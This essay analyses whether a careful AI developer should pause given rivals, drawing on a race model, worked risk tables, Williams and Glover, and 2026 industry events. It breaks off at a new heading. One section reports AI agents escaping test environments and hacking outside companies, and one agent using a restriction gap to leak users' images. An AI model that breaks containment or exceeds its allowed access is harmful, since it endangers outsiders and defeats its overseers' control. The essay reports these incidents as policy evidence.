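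A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, and this costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

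s = μ / (e × n)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. All the teams might prefer a world in which everybody was more careful, but none of them can get there alone.

The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and μ is 2, which means the range of capabilities is twice as wide as the range of safety levels.

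| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and so less to lose by cutting corners. But when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 3.1% with three.

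Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowledge of capabilities also tends to increase the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team can win with a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams. If it were any more careful, it would be worth the runner-up's while to cut its own precautions and overtake. At an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.6 therefore accepts a 40% risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.1 accepts a 90% risk.

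In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a competitor that learns it is close behind has more reason to cut corners, which is a problem for companies that publish how capable their models are. OpenAI recently released its record of how well its models predict text, to help the industry agree on a common measure of progress, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements.

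Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With three teams that know one another's capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 53% to 32%. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states implies that enmity should be high, since he thinks their victory would be terrible. He may be right that it would be, but the same belief makes each side more willing to take risks to win.

### Which team leaves?

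Armstrong and colleagues compare races with different numbers of teams but don't consider what happens when one particular team drops out, though their formulas can show this. One example is a race among three teams that know one another's capabilities, where the risk of disaster is 53%.

If the weakest team leaves, the risk stays at 53%, because the leader was only worried about the runner-up. If the runner-up leaves, the leader's average lead doubles and the risk falls to 19%. If the leader leaves, the runner-up takes over and the risk stays at 53%, because the new leader's average lead over the third team is the same as the old leader's was over the runner-up.

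So in this model, when the leader quits, another team replaces it and the total risk stays the same. The risk would rise, as the displacement objection claims, only if the team that left were more careful than its replacement, and no team in the model is more careful by nature. The teams all want the same things, and the leader can take more precautions only when it has a bigger lead.

The model leaves out a lot. It doesn't represent the passage of time, so a pause can't give anyone time to make AI safer. It also assumes that teams can't copy one another and that one win decides the whole contest. The model is most useful as a reminder that a rival's recklessness depends partly on how closely others are competing with it, which people tend to forget when they treat "the less careful developer" as having a fixed level of risk.

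### A worked example

Suppose a careful company has a 50% chance of being first to build superintelligence. There is a 10% risk of extinction if it is first and a 20% risk if a rival is. The total risk is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the rival is certain to be first and the risk rises to 20%. The displacement objection is based on this increase in risk. On these figures, stopping would kill 400 million more people on average.

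But stopping would probably have other effects. With its closest competitor gone, the rival might spend longer on testing. Stopping is better only if the rival's risk ends up below the total risk when the careful company continues, which is 15% here. If longer testing cut the rival's risk from 20% to 14%, the total would be 14%, and the careful company should stop.

| Careful company's chance of being first | Risk if it is first | Risk if a rival is first | Total risk, and the break-even point |
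|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The objection is strong when the careful company is likely to win and much safer than its rivals, and weak when it is unlikely to win or only slightly safer. The rival would have to cut its risk by 8 percentage points in the second row to make up for the careful company's exit, but by just over one point in the fourth.

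The risk from the rival could also go up. If Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, the rival was copying some of the careful company's precautions and may drop them when nobody sets an example. It might hire the careful company's engineers and take over its customers. The net effect is what matters, and nobody has measured it.

People who fear a rival's success as well as its accidents need a larger reduction in the rival's risk to justify stopping. Suppose a rival's victory is a tenth as bad as extinction even when its AI works as intended. With the figures in the first row, stopping is then better only if the rival's risk falls below 10%, half its original level. For someone who considers a rival's victory much worse than that, no improvement in the rival's safety would justify stopping.

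### How far apart are the developers?

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports that in early 2025 he wanted the United States to use export controls to keep a two-year lead over China, and to spend part of that time on safety. If the two countries were level, he said, nothing would stop both from pushing the technology forward.

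With gaps this small, a company that stops alone probably loses its place within months. That counts against any plan to pause alone for years, but a company can pause for less time than its lead without being overtaken. The same applies to the American companies as a group, which on Amodei's figures have up to a year before a Chinese developer catches up. Lifland points out that this is far short of the many years of slowdown he considers necessary.

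Catching up is also easier than pushing ahead. A follower can use methods it has seen succeed elsewhere, but once it reaches the frontier it has to find its own. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If the danger from China is the only objection to an American pause, he doesn't consider it a very strong one. If he is right, a pause by all the leading American companies would slow AI progress worldwide for a while, though it would also shrink their lead.

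A pause by just one of them would do less. The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. In that case, OpenAI would most likely take the lead if Anthropic stopped. OpenAI would then have more room to slow down, because its next competitor would be further behind than Anthropic had been, but it might not do so.

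These gaps are rough estimates. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. One difficulty is that companies hold back some of their best models. Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, so anyone who compared only public models that spring would have underestimated the company by months, as much as the whole gap between American rivals. Amodei's figures come from an insider, but he is also a competitor with a reason to describe the race as close.

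### Are the careful companies safer?

In the first row of the worked example, the rival is twice as dangerous as the careful company. Evidence of a difference that large between the leading American developers is hard to find.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all attacked outsiders in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents that companies disclosed over the summer. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organizations. In early August, Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test, after a setup mistake gave it internet access. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, in some cases by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository.

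Anthropic has a partial defense. Its models did not technically escape their test environment, because staff had accidentally given them internet access, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The agents in the Hugging Face incident found their own way out. But a careful company is supposed to avoid such mistakes when it sets up tests.

We can't tell from a list like this which company is safest. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, whereas Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so it may look less safe.

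In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work because it feared that its Astra model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report and said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic has usually been the more cautious of the two leading companies in public. Either company may have been right about its own models, but the episode gave reason to reconsider the view that Anthropic was the careful developer and that its exit would hand the lead to a careless OpenAI.

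The differences are clearer between the leading companies and the rest. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same low grade for existential safety and failed xAI, Meta and all the Chinese companies it covered. Amodei said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested, and that it had no safeguards against giving out such information. He was describing a competitor's product, and a model that answers dangerous questions won't necessarily escape control. Still, this evidence supports a version of the objection in which the careful companies are several leading American developers and the careless ones are everybody else. It gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic must not stop because OpenAI would take its place.

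For those two companies, the fourth row of the table is probably closer to the truth than the first. If Anthropic's risk is 18% and OpenAI's is 20%, OpenAI would have to become only slightly safer for Anthropic's exit to do more good than harm.

### Does a careful company speed up the race?

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy. A company has more influence over others when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". To stay in the lead, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, and its competitors respond by building theirs faster.

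Anthropic has been moving fast. The evaluator METR, which had access to the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes much of the increase to AI itself. The company also raised $81 billion that month when it first sold shares to the public. If Anthropic didn't exist, some of this money might have gone to other AI companies, but some probably wouldn't have gone into AI at all.

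Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is running two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the gains in safety are worth the race to superintelligence. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than when the company is in the lead.

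That concession suggests a middle course between racing and quitting. A company could let a competitor take the lead, stay close behind, and keep publishing its safety research and using its principles to attract recruits. The competitor would have somewhat less reason to hurry than if the company were level or ahead. In the 2013 model, though, a rival close behind forces the leader to take risks, so the company would have to fall back far enough to relieve that pressure.

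There is some good evidence for the Race to the Top. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon announced that OpenAI would do the same. Competitors seem to copy practices like this when they require little sacrifice and help with recruitment. Mowshowitz calls the effect of job candidates' comments "a cool dynamic", but worries that some candidates name a responsible practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

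Companies can also copy one another in loosening safety commitments. Several developers have weakened their promises to stop, which are far harder to keep than a promise to host an evaluator. A careful company's example has therefore done more to spread easy precautions than the commitment to stop, which matters most to the pause argument.

Competitors might ease off if a careful company stopped. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's September proposal to slow down, which may mean they would welcome less pressure. But expressing support is easy, and they endorsed a slowdown by everyone, which would require each of them to give up much less than slowing down after a rival had stopped. The best evidence would be what companies did when a rival paused.

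### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI has come closest to testing what happens when one developer stops. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models from working on research tasks in which they could run code or reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practice tasks for rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

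OpenAI used the time for some of the work that pause supporters want. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it isolated its research environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they were now expected to stop the activity. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

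However, the pause was narrow, and other research continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, by 1 September the company had confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and was preparing to release it with stronger safeguards.

According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI says it stopped again later in September, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that this seriously hurt its competitive position. The halt followed several security failures. In one, an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. On 28 September the company also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

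Anthropic did not pause in response. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is some evidence against the hope that a competitor will slow down, at least over a few weeks. But it is hardly a case of a less careful developer taking over, unless Anthropic counts as one, and OpenAI did not stop competing.

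InfoCom notes that OpenAI cites its pause as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. The company presumably means this as an argument for shared standards. But OpenAI stopped some of its work and survived, which is a counterexample to the claim that no company can survive stopping unless its rivals stop too.

Pausing may have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would leave if the company didn't pause. Anthropic expects a developer that pauses to lose its ability to do safety research, but a developer that carries on could lose it too if its safety researchers resign.

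### What Anthropic's delay cost

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay freed more of the company's staff to work on protecting and monitoring its systems, where they repaired more than 18,000 security flaws. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

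Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are so close together. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing all six weeks would cut it nearly in half. But Lifland's group estimated with its forecasting model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so its staff could keep improving their methods.

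The promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would do more. In his estimates, Lifland assumed that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model, so its results are not an independent check. It also examines the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

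| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
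| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A wait before each new model enters service can delay superintelligence by longer than a single wait. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind the new one.

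These numbers disappoint people who want a long pause. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two that he himself says could greatly reduce the risk. But the small numbers also make displacement less of a concern. If Lifland is right, Anthropic got six weeks of extra security work and lost only a few days in the race, which is too little for a rival to take over. The displacement objection is a reason not to stop all research for a long time while others continue, but it doesn't rule out delays that lose so little ground, and there may be many more of them.

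Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This doesn't prove that they approved, because Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, when the company joined several stock indexes. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in October, in the documents for its share sale, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

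Holding back Mythos was a bigger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, but the company was still at the front of the field in November. A company that can give up part of its lead and stay competitive has more room to slow down than the objection implies, although it could lose its place the next time it makes such a decision.

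Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay. The company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Competitors can't confirm the delay either. In the worked example, stopping reduces the total risk only if the rival responds by taking more care, and a rival that can't tell whether Anthropic has stopped has little reason to be more careful.

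## Is a developer excused because someone else would build it anyway?

A developer that can't show that stopping would make the world more dangerous may still argue that stopping would make no difference, because somebody else would build the system. People can accept that somebody else would build it without accepting that this makes it permissible to build. If a hired killer turns down a job, the client may well find another killer, but that doesn't entitle the first one to take it.

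The claim that someone else would build it anyway also leaves open when they would build it and how safe it would be. A rival might build the system a year later, or build a safer one, in which case the first developer has made a difference. What rivals would do also depends on what they expect from one another. A critic of the industry argues in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that AI companies have convinced themselves and much of Washington that nobody can stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, made the weaker claim that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company under that pressure can still slow down, though doing so would put it at a disadvantage.

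### George and the keener chemist

If someone else would build it anyway, the developer's situation resembles a case the philosopher Bernard Williams described in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist who can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

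A utilitarian, who judges an act only by how much good or harm results, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted this. He said people have "projects" and "commitments", and Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains that these can include not wanting to be part of someone else's schemes to hurt people. Williams thought a utilitarian couldn't make sense of George's integrity, because George would have to treat his deepest convictions as just one more feeling to weigh. He also thought that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, so George would be more responsible for weapons he made than for weapons the other man made after George refused.

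Williams thought that other considerations can outweigh keeping one's own hands clean. In his companion example, a traveler named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. They will let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But Jim knows exactly how many people he will save, and the captives are begging him to accept. A frontier developer doesn't know whether carrying on will save anyone, and most of the people it endangers haven't asked it to continue.

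George's case also helps a developer less than it first appears to. Taking the job does some good only because George would work less eagerly than his replacement, whereas a company that wants to lead the field has to work at least as hard as its rivals. Such a company is more like a George who takes the job, works harder than his replacement would have, and argues that the laboratory is safer with him in charge. That could be true if he is much more careful with the chemicals, but he can no longer say that he is slowing the research down.

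### What Glover adds

Jonathan Glover, a philosopher with more sympathy for judging acts by their results, took up the same defense in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He thought it was very hard to dispute, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend entirely on their consequences, although most people don't take it very seriously when a torturer or an assassin uses it.

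Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 baked beans. If each bandit takes a bowl, each has obviously robbed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that we have to count a harm too small to notice as a fraction of the total, which he called the principle of divisibility.

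Being one of thousands of contributors does little to reduce an engineer's responsibility when the possible death toll is so large. If 5,000 people contributed equally to a system with a 10% risk of killing all 8 billion people, each person's share would be 160,000 expected deaths. This is a crude way to divide responsibility, but it gives a sense of the scale.

It doesn't answer the claim that somebody else would do the same work. If another bandit is waiting to take the place of any who refuses, the villagers lose their beans either way. A consequentialist then has to look for other effects of refusing. Glover thought that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". One person's refusal can make it easier for the next person to refuse, even if it prevents nothing by itself.

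He also considered what would happen if people accepted that an act is harmless when it makes no difference. According to the notes from Pomona College, the danger is that they would rationalize terrible behavior with bad arguments of this kind, and one solution is to keep the idea secret from all but a few. Companies that give this defense in public can hardly keep it secret, and they do face the danger, because a developer with billions of dollars at stake is a poor judge of whether its own work is harmless.

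A consequentialist would therefore let a frontier developer continue only if its participation lowers the total risk, counting the example it sets. As the worked example of displacement showed, that depends mainly on how much safer the company is than its rivals and how they would respond. A defender of personal responsibility would hold the company answerable for whatever its own system does. If that system killed everyone, a rival's willingness to build a similar one would be no defense. This view also has a drawback, since a company's refusal to build the system could lead to more deaths. For anyone who follows Williams on Jim, a large and fairly certain benefit could outweigh the company's reasons to refuse, but the fact that a rival would build the system anyway is not itself a benefit.

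### If every developer can say it

Suppose three developers are each about to train an equally dangerous system. If one stopped, the other two would continue, so each can truthfully say that its choice makes no difference. If that excuses them and one of the systems kills everyone, nobody is responsible, even though all three worked toward it and could have prevented it by stopping together. Each soldier in a firing squad could use the same excuse, since the prisoner would die even if that soldier didn't shoot. The excuse must be wrong in such cases, so people can be responsible for an outcome that none of them could have prevented alone.

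The other version of the defense is that a less responsible company would take over. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe that no one else will act responsibly. Samuel Marks, who still works there, is quoted in Gamereactor's *Kunstig intelligens «kan drepe oss alle innen utgangen av tiåret»* as similarly attributing developers' behavior to a mixture of commercial incentives and a conviction that they are racing less responsible companies. But if three companies each believe that the other two are less responsible, at least two of them are wrong, and they probably feel as sure as the third. So a developer that uses this defense needs evidence that outsiders find convincing.

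In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes how such beliefs led to more AI companies. He says OpenAI's founders wanted to keep DeepMind from winning, Anthropic's wanted to keep OpenAI from winning, and xAI's wanted to keep Anthropic from winning. This simplifies the history a great deal, but if it is even partly right, the founders weren't in George's position. George's laboratory had one vacancy, which somebody was going to fill. The founders added new competitors to a race they feared, which gave the existing ones another reason to hurry.

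### "They could just stop"

Several critics have told the companies to act on their own warnings. When *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, which quotes him, notes that the signatories included executives who set the pace of development themselves. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoting their own safety pledges and demanding that they pause (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*).

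David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and opposes most AI regulation, made the longest version of the challenge in September. After Amodei called for pacing and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reports that he said they could agree not to create superintelligence if they didn't want it to exist. He thought slowing down would also be good business, because customers want reliable models and a company whose AI enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability. If the companies refused to slow down without their preferred regulations, he would conclude that they were trying to capture their regulators or influence an election. *動機不純？*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, says he also told them not to pretend that they needed anyone's permission or a suspension of antitrust law.

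Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Amodei says companies at least need a waiver from competition law, so that the authorities don't treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Anthropic told the BBC that the industry would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" to work together on the pace of releases (Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*). Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Amodei also worries more broadly that authoritarian powers would end up with AI.

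The legal answer is a good reply to Sacks, who told two competitors to agree on something and said they needed no waiver to do it. But a company that stops alone isn't colluding with anyone, so to answer Sinofsky, the companies have to rely on the claim that others would build the system anyway.

Some of their leaders have made that claim harder to use. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), a survey of executives' views, quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If he means it, OpenAI can't excuse a reckless decision by pointing to Anthropic, although it could still point to China. Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown because every lab already has "the ability to take its own actions" to train its models safely. By his account, then, competition doesn't force Meta to take risks.

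Sinofsky and Sacks are right that the companies can stop, which makes them responsible for continuing. But neither has shown that stopping would make anyone safer. Sacks himself wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement and that this had to be taken into account.

### What a company owes if it carries on

George could take the job and still campaign to close the laboratory. If he opposed such a campaign, his colleagues would have reason to doubt that he took the job reluctantly. Likewise, if a developer says it builds dangerous systems only because others would build them anyway, it should want to change the circumstances that supposedly leave it no choice.

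A developer that takes risks only because of competition should therefore support binding limits, even ones that cost it money. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory national safety requirements, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Anthropic supports regulation too, but in October 2026 a leak revealed a draft bill that it had been promoting in Congress. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz describes the draft as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He thought Amodei's later explanation was better than the company's first attempts but still found the situation troubling. A company might have good reasons to prefer a weaker bill, such as that only the weaker one could pass. But if competition is the only reason it takes risks, it should explain why it doesn't want the stronger limits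 to apply to everyone.

A developer also owes the public openness, because outsiders can't check the excuse without knowing how dangerous its systems are. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for the independent evaluator METR. According to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026), he wants companies to disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum safety standards, and let independent assessors confirm that they do. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors is a real step in this direction.

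Finally, the company should say when the excuse would no longer apply. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead covers the case in which nobody else is about to build the system. A company that claims to be safer than its rivals should also say at what point it would stop because that was no longer true, since cutting enough corners to stay ahead of a careless rival would make it careless too. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

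### Leaving or staying

Employees face the same question individually, and it is usually easier to replace one researcher than a whole company. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026). He came to believe that even Anthropic couldn't responsibly build such powerful AI without government intervention or an industrywide slowdown. He told TIME he left because AI was speeding up and was not under control, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He "definitely" regretted his earlier work, though he said the world had looked very different three years before.

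At first Coxon meant only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Later he decided that resigning could also be useful. Williams would have recognized the first reason, which holds even if Anthropic finds somebody else to do the work. Whether the resignation was useful depends on what happened afterward. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon gave no documents or specific examples that regulators could act on, but she thinks he made it easier for other researchers to speak. There is some evidence that he did. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after his post, AI workers urged top executives to pause development, and several criticized the industry publicly. This is roughly the effect that Glover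 expected from acts of moral independence, and Anthropic can't undo it by hiring another pretraining researcher.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio addressed researchers he had trained, and others who had learned from his work, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed and that they had real reasons to, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. He rejected both the claim that America must beat China in the race and each company's claim that only it would use AI morally, because he thought no country or company was prepared to build AI safely. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to in order to keep doing work he loved.

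Bengio was also recruiting readers to help organizations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting, but it also strengthens his argument, because a researcher who moves to LawZero adds to the safety work done elsewhere whether or not the old employer fills the vacancy. Benton made a similar choice. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and he wanted to keep the public informed from outside.

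Marks stays at Anthropic to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. He says that many employees of AI developers desperately want to slow down and work out how to build AI more safely. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps workers hold their companies to their safety commitments. She told people considering leaving to also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Coxon, by contrast, described his colleagues as almost resigned to the race and trying to make their own work as safe as possible. He asked them whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

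The case for staying is strongest for someone whose job is to find dangers and who can get the company to act on them, because a replacement may be less willing to object. The case is much weaker for someone whose main work is making models more capable, since doing that job well speeds up the race. But Bengio's warning applies to safety staff too, because a company may use their work to justify releasing a model it would otherwise have held back.

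Staff also have more power together than separately. Kagan (2011) argues that when many people jointly cause harm and no one person's act seems to matter, each act may still have a chance of triggering the harm. If a company would change course after fifty resignations, and nobody knows how many colleagues are ready to go, each person who leaves might be the fiftieth. The same is true of a threat to leave, if managers believe it. Employees who stay to keep their leverage should decide in advance what would make them resign, and tell their managers.

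## Does making a pause conditional on others answer the objection?

A developer that fears losing its lead to less careful rivals can offer to pause on the condition that they pause too. If they refuse, it continues its work and does not give up its lead. Anthropic came close to making this offer in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. It wrote that, given a way to check on competitors, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a market leader was saying it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products. But Anthropic only said what it expected to do, without committing to it, and the means of checking on competitors do not exist yet.

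### Stopping only if the rival stops

In the earlier example, the total risk of extinction was 15% if a careful company and its rival both carried on, and 20% if the careful company stopped alone. If only the rival stopped, the careful company would be first and the risk would be 10%. Suppose that if both stopped, they would use the time to cut the risk from 15% to 7.5%.

| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
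|---|---|---|
| Careful company continues | 15% | 10% |
| Careful company stops | 20% | 7.5% |

The displacement objection concerns the 20% in the bottom left of the table, where a company stops but its rival continues. A company that stops only if its rival stops can never end up there. Its figure is 15% if the rival continues and 7.5% if the rival stops, the lower figure in each column. So in principle a conditional pause avoids the objection completely.

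This still depends on the pause being useful. If the two companies learned nothing and then resumed the race, the risk would return to 15%, and the careful company would have done better to carry on alone at 10%.

The table counts only the risk of extinction, but companies also want to win. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating, but each gains more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A company might profit most if its rival stopped and it didn't. A conditional promise makes this less tempting because the rival will resume as soon as it finds out, so the company gains only the time before it is discovered. Two weeks would matter little, but six months could decide the race, because the leading American companies are only a few months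 apart.

Two companies can also keep their conditional promises without ever pausing if each waits for the other to stop first, so they need a shared date or event that starts the pause. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause also needs rules about what ends it and who decides. The 2023 open letter had no binding trigger or way to check compliance, and Felstead notes that no lab paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

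### Checking, enforcing and including everyone

Suppose the careful company isn't sure whether its rival has really stopped. On the figures in the table, stopping while the rival continues raises the risk by 5 percentage points, from 15% to 20%. Stopping when the rival has also stopped lowers it by 2.5 points, from 10% to 7.5%. The company should therefore stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival has stopped too. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence, but a press release from the rival probably would not.

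The simplest way to enforce a pause is for the other developers to resume when one cheats. This protects the honest companies, but it also ends the pause, so a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable is better. A government can fine a company or shut down its data center. Governments have fewer options against one another, and threatening a nuclear-armed state with force over a training run could itself cause a catastrophe.

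The agreement also has to include everyone who could continue frontier development. Otherwise the displacement objection applies to its members as a group, and they can safely pause only until outsiders catch up.

### The proposals

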